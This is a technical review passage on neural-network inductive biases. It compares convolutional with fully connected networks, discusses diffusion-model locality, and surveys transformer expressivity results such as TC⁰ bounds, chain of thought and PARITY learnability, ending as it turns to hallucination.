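A fully connected layer links every output unit to every input. A convolutional layer has local connections, so each output unit receives only a small patch of the image, often 3 by 3 pixels. It also shares weights, applying the same small set, called a filter, at every position. Each filter produces one channel, a grid of outputs that shows how strongly each patch matches the filter.

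Local connections and weight sharing remove nearly all the weights in a fully connected layer. Suppose the input is a 32 by 32 image in three colours, or 3,072 numbers, and the output has 64 channels of the same size, or 65,536 units. A fully connected layer has 3,072 × 65,536 = 201,326,592 weights. If each output unit is connected only to a 3 by 3 patch in three colours, it has 27 inputs, and the layer has 65,536 × 27 = 1,769,472 weights. If all the units in a channel also share their weights, the layer has only 64 × 27 = 1,728.

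Sharing weights makes the layer translation equivariant, meaning that if the input shifts by some number of pixels, the output shifts by the same number. A filter that detects an ear in one corner of a photograph therefore detects it in any other corner, without training examples of ears there. The equivariance is exact only if the image wraps round at its edges. Most networks surround the image with zeros instead, which breaks it near the border.

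A fully connected layer can do everything that a convolutional layer can. Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023), in *Scaling MLPs*, illustrate this with an image of two rows and three columns and a 2 by 2 filter with weights f₁ to f₄. The filter fits in two positions, so there are two output units. If we list the six pixels row by row, the weights of the two units are

(f₁, f₂, 0, f₃, f₄, 0) and (0, f₁, f₂, 0, f₃, f₄).

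A fully connected layer could have any twelve numbers here. The convolution sets four of them to zero and allows only four different values among the other eight. Every convolutional network is thus a fully connected network with particular weights, so a fully connected network can represent any function that a convolutional one can. The advantage of convolution must therefore come from which functions training finds and how much data it needs to find them.

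### A task that separates the two architectures

Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, proved that convolutional networks can need far less data than fully connected ones. Their argument uses a symmetry of the training algorithm. Suppose we rotate all the inputs, both training and test, in the space of pixel values. Each pixel is replaced by a mixture of many pixels, which is different from turning the picture round. The first layer of a fully connected network computes only weighted sums of its inputs, so if we rotate its weights in the same way, every sum is unchanged. Gaussian starting weights are equally likely before and after the rotation, and each step of gradient descent rotates with the data. Training on rotated data therefore gives the same distribution of predictions as training on the original data, whatever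 the depth or width of the network.

An algorithm with this symmetry cannot use the fact that its inputs are pixels. If it can learn a task from a given number of examples, it can learn every rotated version of that task from the same number.

A simple example shows how the symmetry can hurt generalisation. Each input has d entries, all zero except one, which is +1 or −1, and the label is the sign of that entry. Because of the symmetry, the prediction for a new input can depend on that input only through its inner products with the training inputs. If no training input has its non-zero entry in the same position, these inner products are all zero and the prediction is no better than chance. With 1,000 positions and fewer than 500 training examples, this is true of at least half of all new inputs, so the error is at least 25%.

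In the main theorem, the input consists of two blocks of d independent Gaussian numbers, and the label indicates which block has the larger sum of squares. A suitable convolutional network squares the numbers, adds them within each block and compares the totals. It has only a few weights to learn, however large d is, so the number of examples it needs for a given accuracy does not grow with d.

A fully connected network with the rotation symmetry must be able to learn all the rotated versions too. If x and y are the two blocks, these versions include the sign of x·Uy for every d by d rotation matrix U, and specifying U takes d(d − 1)/2 numbers. Each label provides at most one bit, so the network needs on the order of d² examples to tell the versions apart. If each block is one colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image, d is 1,024 and specifying U takes 523,776 numbers.

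Gaussian inputs have the same distribution after any rotation, so this single task is hard for all rotation-symmetric algorithms. Ng's 2004 technique could find a hard task only for an algorithm fixed in advance, and changing the step size or penalty might have made that task easy. Li and colleagues also trained networks to tell whether the first colour channel of an image had a larger norm than the second. Convolutional networks consistently did better than fully connected ones on random noise and on CIFAR-10 images.

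The result depends on the training algorithm as well as the architecture. SGD with momentum and weight decay has the rotation symmetry. Adam adjusts the step size separately for each parameter, so it has only a weaker symmetry, which means that shuffling the input pixels the same way in every example makes no difference. Li and colleagues use a task with a ring of d pixels, two of which are lit. The algorithm must learn to tell whether the lit pixels are side by side or have one dark pixel between them. Any algorithm with the shuffling symmetry needs at least d/10 examples, or 1,000 for a ring of 10,000 pixels, to bring its average error down to 25%. A convolutional network can learn the task perfectly from nine examples with 99% probability.

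Both tasks are artificial, and the theorems do not show how much convolution helps with photographs. They also do not cover training on randomly shifted copies of the images, a common practice. Shifting an image requires knowing which pixels are neighbours, so this kind of training has neither symmetry.

### Good solutions that ordinary training misses

d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2019), in *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions*, studied the same difference on real images. They trained a convolutional network with three layers on CIFAR-10, without altering the images, and it reached a test accuracy of about 72%. At several points during training, they copied it into a fully connected network that computed the same function, with zeros for all the missing connections. They then continued training with every weight free to change.

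A fully connected network of the same size with ordinary starting weights reached only 55% to 57.5%. When the team copied the convolutional network before training it, the fully connected version reached 62.5%. When they copied it after about 20 passes through the data, the fully connected version slightly outperformed the fully trained convolutional network. A larger network showed a similar pattern on CIFAR-100.

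The weight space of the fully connected network therefore contains solutions at least as good as the convolutional one. Gradient descent can improve on them when it starts nearby, but from an ordinary random start it reaches different solutions. In the network that started nearby, the weights outside the local patches contributed at most 8% of the overall norm even after further training, compared with about 97% in an ordinary fully connected network. These extra weights had learned rough silhouettes of whole objects. They were useless alone but raised accuracy when combined with the local filters.

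The 62.5% result fits Das and colleagues' finding that a network's starting weights can have a lasting effect. But a convolutional start recovered less than half of the advantage, so the constraints must also help early in training. d'Ascoli and colleagues describe the good solutions as rare regions of weight space. If they are right, fully connected networks on images are a problem for the volume hypothesis, because typical solutions would be worse than the best ones gradient descent can reach. However, they inferred this rarity from where training ended and did not measure any volumes.

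### Learning local connections

In *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, Neyshabur (2020) tested the effects of local connections and weight sharing separately. He compared convolutional networks with locally connected ones, which have the same connections but separate weights at each position, and with fully connected ones. He used a deep design with eight convolutional layers and a shallow design with one, both ending in two fully connected layers.

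| Design | Measure | Convolutional | Locally connected | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep | Weights | 1.45 million | 3.42 million | 256 million |
| Deep | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | 89.79% | 86.07% | 63.62% |
| Shallow | Weights | 138 million | 147 million | 256 million |
| Shallow | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | 87.05% | 85.86% | 78.63% |

(All accuracies are after 4,000 passes through the data.)

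Removing weight sharing lowered accuracy by 3.7 points in the deep design and 1.2 in the shallow one. Removing local connections as well lowered it by another 22.5 and 7.2 points. Most of the benefit of convolution in these networks therefore came from local connections. The experiment may understate the value of sharing, though, because Neyshabur trained on randomly altered images. If the alterations move objects around, a locally connected network can learn similar filters at different positions without sharing weights.

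Neyshabur then tried to get a fully connected network to learn local connections by itself. At each step of SGD, his method, β-LASSO, also moves every weight a constant amount towards zero, then sets every weight with magnitude below a threshold to exactly zero. The Occam bound motivates this method, since a network with few non-zero weights has a short description. Sharing weights also shortens the description, but only if the pattern of sharing is easy to describe, as in a convolution.

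The method raised the accuracy of the shallow fully connected network from 78.63% to 85.19%, close to the locally connected network's 85.86%. Its first layer kept fewer weights than the locally connected network's, and most of them formed local patches. Within a patch, the network often skipped pixels, perhaps because immediate neighbours carry almost the same information.

As Neyshabur points out, the β-LASSO training rule contains no information about images and would give the same result if all the pixels were shuffled. But the random alterations of the training images are applied to intact pictures, so they may have supplied some information about which pixels are neighbours. Bachmann and colleagues found that their fully connected networks learned more local features when trained on altered images.

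In an artificial setting, a fully connected network can learn convolutional structure from the data alone, as Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) showed in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*. They generated images with the same statistics at every position, in two classes that differed only in the distance over which pixels were correlated. A network with one fully connected hidden layer of 100 units, trained by plain SGD, classified more than 98% of the images correctly. About half of the hidden units ended up with large weights only in one small region of the image. In similar runs with more units, these regions together covered the whole image, and the weights resembled the filters of a convolutional network trained on the same task.

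The local filters depended on the sharp edges in the images. As a control, Ingrosso and Goldt used Gaussian images with the same correlations between pairs of pixels but without sharp edges. The network classified these almost as well, but none of its units became local. Averages and pairwise correlations determine everything else about a Gaussian distribution. When these are the same at every position, the natural patterns for a network to learn are waves that extend across the whole image. Local filters appeared only when groups of more than two pixels had structure beyond their pairwise correlations, as they do in photographs.

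In one experiment, Ingrosso and Goldt used 40 million images of 20 by 20 pixels, or 100,000 examples per pixel. They also note that fully connected networks do not develop this structure in ordinary image classification without special help. Data can therefore replace the built-in structure in principle, but not with plain SGD on data sets of the usual size.

### Replacing structure with data

Bachmann and colleagues studied how much more data helps fully connected networks, also called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), on real photographs. They trained MLPs with modern techniques and up to 124 million weights. They first trained some of the networks to classify about 12 million photographs into 11,000 classes, a step called pre-training, and then trained them further on the target data set.

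| Network and training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, target data only, images unaltered | 58.1% | 8.7% |
| MLP, target data only, images altered at random | 75.4% | 31.7% |
| MLP, pre-trained on unaltered images | 69.9% | 15.2% |
| MLP, pre-trained on altered images | 91.5% | 38.7% |
| Larger MLP, pre-trained on altered images | 94.2% | 43.3% |
| The same, averaging its predictions over 100 crops of each test image | 95.5% | 51.5% |
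| ResNet18 (convolutional), target data only, images altered | 93.2% | 69.7% |

On CIFAR-10, pre-training closed the gap between the MLP and a convolutional network trained only on that dataset. On ImageNet, a gap of 18 points remained. Image size may explain part of it, since the MLPs used 64 by 64 pixel versions and ResNet18 used the original resolution. The large gain from averaging over many crops suggests that the MLP also has trouble with off-centre objects, a problem that convolution addresses directly.

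The alterations, which were random flips, random crops and blends of two images, were at least as important as the extra photographs. An MLP pre-trained on 12 million unaltered photographs did worse on CIFAR-10 than one trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with alterations. Random crops teach the network that moving an object does not change its class. The altered training data thus restored some of the knowledge about images that had been removed from the architecture.

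Bachmann and colleagues also measured how best to divide a growing amount of computation between more weights and more training examples. For MLPs, the best number of weights grew as the computation to the power 0.35, and the best number of examples as the computation to the power 0.65. With ten times as much computation, an MLP should have about 2.2 times as many weights and 4.5 times as many examples. An earlier study of transformers that model language had found that they should have about 3.2 times as many of both. This supports the idea that a network with less built-in structure needs more data to make up for it.

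They also found that MLPs, unlike convolutional networks, generalised better with large batches. Many theories of SGD's implicit bias are based on fully connected networks, so this result is a reason to be cautious about applying those theories to other architectures.

The best-known challenge to convolution is the vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues published in 2021. It cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, with a marker for its position. A mechanism called attention then lets each patch draw on information from any other, however distant. The design has no translation equivariance, but it keeps some structure because it works with patches and applies the same weights to each. According to Bachmann and colleagues, vision transformers have more difficulty with small data sets than convolutional networks but outperformed them in very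 large experiments. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), a review, drew the common conclusion that the more data one has, the less inductive bias one needs.

In 2023, however, Smith and colleagues found that convolutional networks match vision transformers when both are trained with the same amount of computation. The earlier results therefore show that a network can do very well without convolution, but not that convolution holds a network back when data are plentiful. Comparing final accuracy reveals little more, because equally accurate architectures can learn different functions.

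### Predicting individual images from locality and equivariance

A better test of an inductive bias is whether it predicts what a particular network will do. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) makes such predictions for networks that generate images. A diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step until an image appears. During training, it receives images with added noise and learns in which direction to change their pixels to make the images more like those in the training set.

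For a finite training set, the best possible direction has an exact formula. At a stage where the process has multiplied each training image φ by a factor s and added noise of variance v, a noisy image x assigns φ a weight proportional to

exp(−‖x − sφ‖² / 2v).

The noisy image then moves towards the weighted average of the shrunken training images. The closer it gets to one of them, the larger that image's weight becomes, so the process ends at a copy of a training image. A diffusion model that did its training task perfectly could therefore only reproduce its training set. Real diffusion models usually produce new images, so something must keep them from the perfect solution.

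Kamb and Ganguli derived the best possible direction for a model that is both local and translation equivariant. Because the model is local, it compares only the patch around each pixel with patches of the training images, so different parts of the picture can move towards different training images. Equivariance allows a patch to match training patches from any position. The model therefore produces a mosaic of patches from many images, in which neighbouring patches have to fit together.

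The simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and patches of 3 by 3 pixels. The perfect solution could generate only these two images, but the local model can generate any pattern in which each pixel has the same colour as the majority of the 3 by 3 patch around it. A large image allows an enormous number of such patterns.

To test the theory, they gave the formula and a trained convolutional network the same starting noise and compared the resulting images pixel by pixel. They measured the match by r², which is 1 for a perfect prediction. On each of four data sets, the median r² for the type of network that the formula predicted best was between 0.90 and 0.96 in their detailed results, and between 0.94 and 0.96 in their summary. The formula, which involves no training of its own, also reproduced some of the networks' mistakes.

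Besides locality and equivariance, Kamb and Ganguli's formula needs a patch size, which they measured on the trained networks. It shrinks as an image forms, to less than about five pixels in the last stages. The formula also accounts for the zeros around the border, so patches at an edge or corner match only training patches in the same kind of place. The images were at most 32 by 32 pixels. For a network that also had attention layers, the median r² on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.77, though the formula without any constraints reached only 0.48. Where the formula predicted a mosaic, this network often produced a recognisable object against a smoother background.

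The theory does not explain why the patches are so small. One of the two architectures, a ResNet, can never use more than a 17 by 17 region at one step. The other, a UNet, can use the entire image but still relied on small patches in the last stages, so training or the data must have contributed to its locality. A rival account, which *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) lists among its references, attributes the locality of image diffusion models to the statistics of the data.

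### Where convolution is the wrong bias

Convolution can also rule out the right answer. Suppose each image has one bright pixel, and the task is to say whether it is in the left or right half. If a network consists of convolutional layers that wrap round at the edges, followed by an average over all positions, its output is the same wherever the pixel is, so its accuracy is no better than chance however much data it is trained on. A linear model with a weight of −1 for every pixel on the left and +1 for every pixel on the right classifies every image correctly. Convolution is also a poor fit for images whose pixels have been shuffled, because locality is then useless.

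Padding the border with zeros reduces the first problem, because it lets a network infer positions in the image. When Kamb and Ganguli trained on handwritten digits using networks that instead joined opposite edges of the image, the resulting images looked more like textures and less like separate digits.

Position matters even more in CelebA, a collection of photographs of faces in which the eyes, nose and mouth are always in about the same places. On this data set, a local but non-equivariant version of the theory matched the UNet's images better than the equivariant version did, with a median r² of about 0.90. The UNet had evidently learned to use absolute position, and it produced better-structured faces than the ResNet, which has no information about absolute position far from the border. On the other three data sets, the UNet behaved as if it were equivariant except near the border.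 Its architecture favours equivariance but does not enforce it, so training on CelebA could override that preference.

Too much locality causes a different kind of mistake. Kamb and Ganguli's networks, trained on pictures of clothing, sometimes generated trousers with three legs or shirts with three sleeves, and the theory predicted many of these errors. In the last stages, the networks fill in regions more than a few pixels apart independently, so a region can become a leg regardless of how many legs there are already. Not every weakness of image networks comes from convolution. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found that replacing convolution with attention had little effect on how much a classifier relied on texture instead of shape.

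## What a transformer can compute and what it learns

A fully connected network can represent every function that a convolutional network can, but d'Ascoli and colleagues found that ordinary training on photographs misses the best of these solutions. A proof that some setting of the weights computes a function therefore doesn't guarantee that training will find one. A proof that no setting computes the function does rule out learning it, provided that the proof's assumptions about precision, input length and number of steps hold. People use both kinds of result to predict what language models will or won't do.

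### Depth and the tent map

The tent map takes a number x between 0 and 1 and gives 2x if x is at most 1/2, and 2 − 2x otherwise. Its graph rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Two ReLU units can compute it, because 2 × ReLU(x) − 4 × ReLU(x − 1/2) has slope 2 before the midpoint and slope −2 after it. Applying the map to its own output gives two narrower tents side by side, with four straight pieces. Each further application doubles the number of pieces, so ten applications use 20 ReLU units in ten layers and give 1,024 pieces.

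In a network with one input and one hidden layer, each ReLU unit adds at most one bend, so m units give at most m + 1 linear pieces. Matching the ten-layer network exactly would take at least 1,023 units. A much smaller shallow network can't approximate it well either. The composed map crosses 1/2 1,024 times, while a single hidden layer of 100 units can cross it at most 101 times. The shallow network is therefore on the wrong side of 1/2 for at least 411 of the 1,025 stretches between the composed map's crossings. Telgarsky used functions like this in 2015 and 2016 to prove that some deep networks have no good shallow approximation of reasonable size.

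Such functions are hard to learn. Nine more tents follow the first, and each can double an error. An error of 0.001 in the first tent's output can grow to 512 × 0.001, or about 0.5, in the final output. Weights that are almost right therefore give badly wrong answers, and it is hard to tell from the loss which way to adjust them.

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz proved a related result in 2019 for fractal patterns, which also have detail at every scale. If most of the data depend on the finest details, gradient descent is likely to fail, even though a deep network of modest size can represent the pattern. If the coarse details already give a fair answer, gradient descent has a starting point. So for some data, whether a deep network trains successfully depends on whether a shallower one could do reasonably well, and they conjecture that this is true in general. If they are right, gradient descent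 can't learn the functions that best show the power of depth.

### What a transformer can do in one pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of its input into a list of numbers and adds information about the token's position. In each layer, a step called attention computes a score between each position and every position it has access to. The softmax function turns each position's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the position is updated with the weighted average of the numbers at the accessible positions. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. In language models, a position has access only to itself and earlier positions, and the output at the last position predicts the next token. To write text, the model adds a token to its input and runs again.

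A transformer has the same number of layers however long its input is, so one pass consists of a few large parallel steps. Computer scientists therefore compare transformers with circuits of logic gates whose depth is constant and whose size grows at most polynomially with the input. The class AC⁰ allows AND, OR and NOT gates, and TC⁰ also allows majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer can compute only functions in TC⁰ in a single pass, if its numbers have about log n bits of precision for an input of n tokens.

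The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) outlines the proof, which replaces each operation in a layer with a small circuit and joins these circuits together. Averaging n numbers is the step that requires majority gates. Because the number of layers is constant, the depth of the whole circuit is constant too.

What a transformer can compute depends on the assumed precision. Log n precision is about 20 bits for a million tokens. If the number of bits stays fixed as the input grows, the limit drops to AC⁰, which cannot even compute majority. With unlimited precision, a transformer can compute much more, but most researchers consider this unrealistic.

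It is also unclear how much TC⁰ leaves out, because nobody has proved that it is smaller than the class of all problems a computer can solve in polynomial time. The usual example of a task thought to be beyond a single pass is working out the final order of five objects after a long list of rearrangements. If a widely believed conjecture is true, no single transformer can do this in one pass for lists of every length, although a large enough transformer can do it for any fixed length.

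### What intermediate steps add

The task becomes easy if the model may write down the new order after each rearrangement. Each token it writes starts another pass that can use the results of earlier passes, so the depth of the computation grows with the number of tokens. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect results showing that how much this helps depends on how many tokens the model may write.

| Intermediate tokens for an input of length n | What the transformer can compute |
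|---|---|
| About log n | Still only functions in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | Everything computable in linear time, and nothing that needs more than quadratic time |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can compute |

(The second and third rows describe transformers that average over the highest-scoring positions instead of using softmax. All rows assume about log n bits of precision.)

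In the proofs, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols while moving along a tape. Each token records one step. The transformer adds up the past moves to work out the machine's current position on the tape. It then finds the last step at which the machine was there and reads the symbol the machine wrote.

This is again only a result about representation. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (Huang, Wang and Lee, 2025) proved that, in one simple setting, training also finds the step-by-step solution. The model is a single attention layer without softmax, and its task is to recover the d weights of a linear rule from n examples of inputs and outputs. Without intermediate steps, it can do no better than one step of gradient descent, which leaves an average squared error of (d + 1)/(n + d + 1)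 relative to the size of the true weights. With ten weights and 20 noiseless examples, the error is 35%, although ten examples are enough to determine the weights exactly.

When the model can write down a series of estimates, it can carry out many steps and recover the weights almost exactly. Huang and colleagues prove that gradient descent with infinitely small steps and unlimited data reaches this solution. But the training data contained the correct intermediate estimates, so the model did not have to discover that it should proceed in steps.

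### PARITY

PARITY, the task of telling whether a string has an odd number of ones, is simple for a transformer that writes out intermediate steps. For 1011, it writes the running answers 1, 1, 0, 1. Chiang and Cholak showed in 2022 that a transformer can also compute PARITY in a single pass, by constructing weights that do so. For a string of length n with k ones, their network averages the string to get k/n, uses this to mark position k, and checks whether that position is odd or even.

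Training rarely finds such a solution. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained four-layer transformers on PARITY. With eight-bit strings and 65,536 training examples, the five runs got between 49.7% and 59.1% of the training examples right, where guessing gives 50%. The failure cannot be due to a lack of data or capacity, because there are only 256 such strings, and by Zhang and colleagues' construction a two-layer network with 520 weights could memorise all the answers.

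Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah gave one explanation in 2017, which applies to any network. They considered the parity of an unknown subset of n bits. The target affects the gradient for a weight only through the average of h(x)g(x), where h(x) is the correct answer (+1 or −1) and g(x) is the rate at which the output changes with that weight. There are 2ⁿ possible parities, and any two agree on exactly half of all strings, so they are perpendicular as vectors. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of these averages over all the parities add up to at most the average of g². For a typical parity, the part of the gradient that depends on the target is thus only about 2^(−n/2) times the size of g.

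With 30 bits, the signal is one part in about 33,000, so a batch would need about a billion examples for it to stand out from the sampling noise. Yet a few dozen examples determine the subset, and ordinary algebra can find it, because each example gives one equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. The gradient hardly depends on which subset is correct. The problem is milder if the parity involves only a few bits. There are about 2.8 million ways to choose three bits out of 256, which gives a signal of one part in about 1,700. Altabaa and colleagues trained small transformers that sometimes learned the parity of a few hidden bits, but with strings of 64 bits or more, at most one run in 25 succeeded at each length.

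The argument is about the average over all subsets, so an architecture could still favour the parity of all the bits. Hahn and Rofin explained in 2024 why transformers don't. A function's sensitivity at a string is the number of single-bit flips that would change the answer. For the parity of n bits, this is always n. For the majority of 100 bits, it is about 8 on average, because a single flip matters only when the vote is close. In a transformer that averages over n tokens, flipping one bit changes the average by only about 1/n. To turn that into a different answer, the network needs either very large weights or layer normalisation, which divides the numbers at each position by their spread and can greatly enlarge small differences. Either way, slight changes to the weights spoil the result. Hahn and Rofin proved that solutions for highly sensitive functions lie in sharp minima, which become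 sharper as inputs get longer.

This also explains why intermediate steps help. Each running answer depends only on the previous answer and the next bit, so each step has a sensitivity of 2 however long the string is.

#### Random transformers

A result from June 2026 connects sensitivity with the volume of weight space. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, count the strings of sensitivity zero, on which no single flip changes the answer. PARITY has none. They prove that a transformer with random weights, L layers and width D almost surely has at least

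N^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

such strings at every sufficiently large length N. The weight settings that compute PARITY at all lengths therefore have zero volume. In their experiments, random transformers had low sensitivity on most strings, and this bias persisted after training.

Kövér and colleagues call functions without such strings "provably unlearnable", which goes further than their proof. Gradient descent can reach a set of zero volume. In the linear model with two weights, the solutions form a line, which has no area, and gradient descent converges to it every time. The theorem also covers the function that returns the first bit, yet Kövér and colleagues observe that transformers learn this function reliably at moderate lengths. Nor can the theorem explain the failure on eight bits. For four layers and a width of 256, the formula gives more strings than exist at any length between 2 and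 about 200, so "sufficiently large" must mean a length of at least about 200.

Kövér and colleagues also prove a limit for transformers that add a small constant ε to the variance in layer normalisation, as real ones do to avoid dividing by zero. If each answer must be clear by a fixed margin, such a transformer gives the same answer to all inputs that are long enough. The proof uses the square of a bound on how much layer normalisation can enlarge a difference. That bound is (1 + 1/√ε)^L, where L is the number of layers. With four layers and the common value ε = 0.00001, its square is about 10²⁰. Leaving other constants aside, the theorem therefore doesn't restrict what a transformer can compute on inputs shorter than about 10²⁰ tokens.

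### Predicting learning from short programs

Some researchers have looked for a kind of representability that predicts learning. In 2021 Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. Zhou and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that a transformer trained on short inputs tends to handle longer ones if a short program in a restricted version of RASP solves the task at every length. They rewrote addition and parity problems in forms that short programs can solve, and models trained on the rewritten problems did much better on long inputs.

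C-RASP is a simpler language in which the only way to combine information from different positions is to count. A C-RASP program can check whether brackets are balanced by counting the opening and closing brackets up to each position. It accepts the string if the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones and the totals are equal at the end. No C-RASP program computes PARITY. In 2025, Xinting Huang and colleagues analysed an idealised learner that chooses the simplest transformer that fits all inputs up to some length. They proved that this learner goes on to handle longer inputs if the task has a program in a suitable version of C-RASP. Gradient descent is not known to choose transformers this way.

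*From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, July 2026) applies the narrow-teacher theorem to such programs, using a small transformer that runs the program as the teacher. As in the original theorem, the number of examples required depends mainly on how many weights must have particular values for the large transformer to contain the small one. This count grows in proportion to the width, while the total number of weights grows with its square. The bracket program has seven operations and nine variables. In a transformer with seven layers and width 256, the count is about 167,000 out of roughly 2.8 million weights, ignoring an unspecified constant in the teacher's width. With 16 values per weight, guaranteeing an error below 10% takes about 4.6 million examples, compared with about 76 million if all the weights are counted. The bound concerns random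 sampling, and Rizvi-Martel and colleagues have not tested it in experiments.

### Seven theories against trained models

Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories of what transformers can do with the results of training. For each of 19 tasks, such as majority, PARITY, addition, balanced brackets and graph search, they worked out whether each theory implies that the task is easy or hard. Where the literature had no answer, they proved one. They then ran three experiments, counting a task as easy if a model scored at least 90% at the largest size, after correcting for guessing.

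One experiment trained small transformers on up to 65,536 examples and tested them on new examples of the same length, up to 256. Another trained transformers on lengths 8 to 32 and tested them on lengths up to 256, using 27 combinations of model size and method for encoding positions. A third gave the tasks to five commercial or open language models, which had to answer without intermediate reasoning.

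| Theory | How it models a transformer | Same length | Longer inputs | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | Counts over earlier positions | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
| Star-free languages | Each position selects one earlier position | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
| AC⁰ | Each position selects one position anywhere | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| BAPO | Little information passes from earlier to later text | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
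| TC⁰ | Constant-depth circuits with majority gates | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| MPC | Computers that exchange short messages | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| Average sensitivity | Hard if sensitivity grows in proportion to length | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Calling every task hard | None | 11 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 15 of 17 |

(The numbers show how many predictions agreed with the experiments. The last row is a baseline calculated from the number of tasks on which the models failed.)

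For language models, the baseline of calling every task hard beats all seven theories, so a theory's score there mostly reflects how often it predicts failure. For longer inputs, only C-RASP clearly beats the baseline among the theories that cover all the tasks. The results for TC⁰ show the asymmetry between the two kinds of theorem. In the same-length experiment, both tasks it classes as hard were hard, but only 8 of the 17 it classes as easy were easy.

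C-RASP cannot look up a token by its content, so it wrongly predicts that it is hard to find the last earlier occurrence of a symbol and return what came next. The small transformers learned this lookup, and 5 of the 27 configurations also managed it on longer inputs. But they managed two lookups in a row only at length 8 and never managed three, although transformers can represent both.

Some failures also went away when the training changed. Small transformers could not learn to determine whether a graph contains a given connection until Altabaa and colleagues gave them feedback on every connection instead of only on the final answer. For brackets nested to any depth, one of five runs in a single configuration worked up to length 256. That configuration had no position encoding, which suits the C-RASP program because the program only counts. No encoding worked for all tasks, and none of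 the theories explains which one will work.

### Solutions that exist but training misses

Researchers can prove that a solution exists by writing it directly into a network's weights, a technique called neural compilation. In *Mind The Gap*, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) did this for graph attention networks, which are similar to transformers except that each node attends only to its neighbours. They compiled breadth-first search, which explores a graph outwards in all directions at once, and Bellman–Ford, which finds shortest paths. A network with about 500 weights was enough for Bellman–Ford, after small changes to the architecture.

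The compiled algorithms were exact, but the trained networks were not, even though they had far more weights. On graphs larger than those in training, the trained networks averaged 94.8% for breadth-first search and 86.6% for Bellman–Ford. Their attention stopped resembling the algorithms after the first few steps. When Saldyt and Kambhampati continued training from compiled weights, some runs moved away from the correct solution, depending on the order of the data.

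Depth-first search, which follows one path to its end before trying another, did much worse. It scored about 99% on graph sizes seen in training but only 11.8% on larger graphs. Longer records of intermediate states do not explain why it did worse, because breadth-first search still scored 92.9% when its records were artificially lengthened. Saldyt and Kambhampati suggest that gradient descent is best at learning shallow, parallel algorithms. The two compiled algorithms give firmer evidence that training can fail to find algorithms a transformer can compute, since the failure on depth-first search could also reflect a limit of the architecture.

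A failure to learn isn't necessarily permanent either. In the path-star task, a graph has several arms that start from one node, and a language model must write out the arm that ends at a given target. Only the first choice is difficult, because after that the model can follow the connections. During ordinary training the model sees the correct earlier nodes, so it learns to follow connections but not to choose the arm. With five arms it gets the right one about 20% of the time. Earlier work took this as a sign that learning to predict the next token is not enough for planning.

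In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) trained the same kind of model with some of the earlier nodes hidden, and it learned the task on small graphs. Hiding nodes forces the model to practise shorter versions of the search that it needs for the first choice. Several other small changes also worked, so the original failure was neither a limit on what the model can represent nor a fixed limit of next-token training. Some difficulty remains, because all of these methods became less reliable on larger graphs.

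### From theorems to predictions about language models

Universal approximation removes one reason to expect a network to fail at a task, but gives no reason to expect that it will learn the task. Yun and colleagues proved in 2020 that large enough transformers can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences, and their result covers the transformers that failed on eight-bit PARITY. There is better reason to expect learning when a short program that suits the architecture solves the task and the solution tolerates small changes in the weights, though this is still not a guarantee.

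A proof that transformers cannot solve some problem does not show that language models cannot reason. Such proofs usually concern a single pass and inputs of unlimited length, and many depend on unproven conjectures. They also show only that a transformer cannot be right on every input, so a model could fail on rare inputs and still be useful. In Altabaa and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved most of the tasks up to length 128 when it could reason in intermediate steps. The exceptions were addition, one of the retrieval tasks, and brackets, where the answer format was probably to blame. Without intermediate reasoning, language models failed even at majority, which small transformers learn easily, so the architecture cannot be the reason for that failure.

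Limits on a single pass still matter when a system has to answer at once, or when its reasoning is very short compared with the input. A transformer that writes only about log n intermediate tokens cannot compute anything outside TC⁰, as the table of intermediate steps shows.

Guo (2026) goes much further in a doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon*, arguing that a transformer's number of layers and width set a maximum depth of reliable reasoning that no training can change. Guo puts this limit at between 19 and 31 steps for twelve architectures and reports that further training on ideal solutions recovered less than four percentage points of accuracy. Those measurements may describe the tested models well, but one failed attempt at training cannot show that all training would fail. The general claim also conflicts with the theorems on intermediate steps unless it depends on further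 assumptions about what each step can pass on.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli define hallucination as any difference between a model's answer and the correct one, where a computable function determines the correct answer to every question. They prove that for any list of models that a program could generate, there is such a function on which every model in the list hallucinates.

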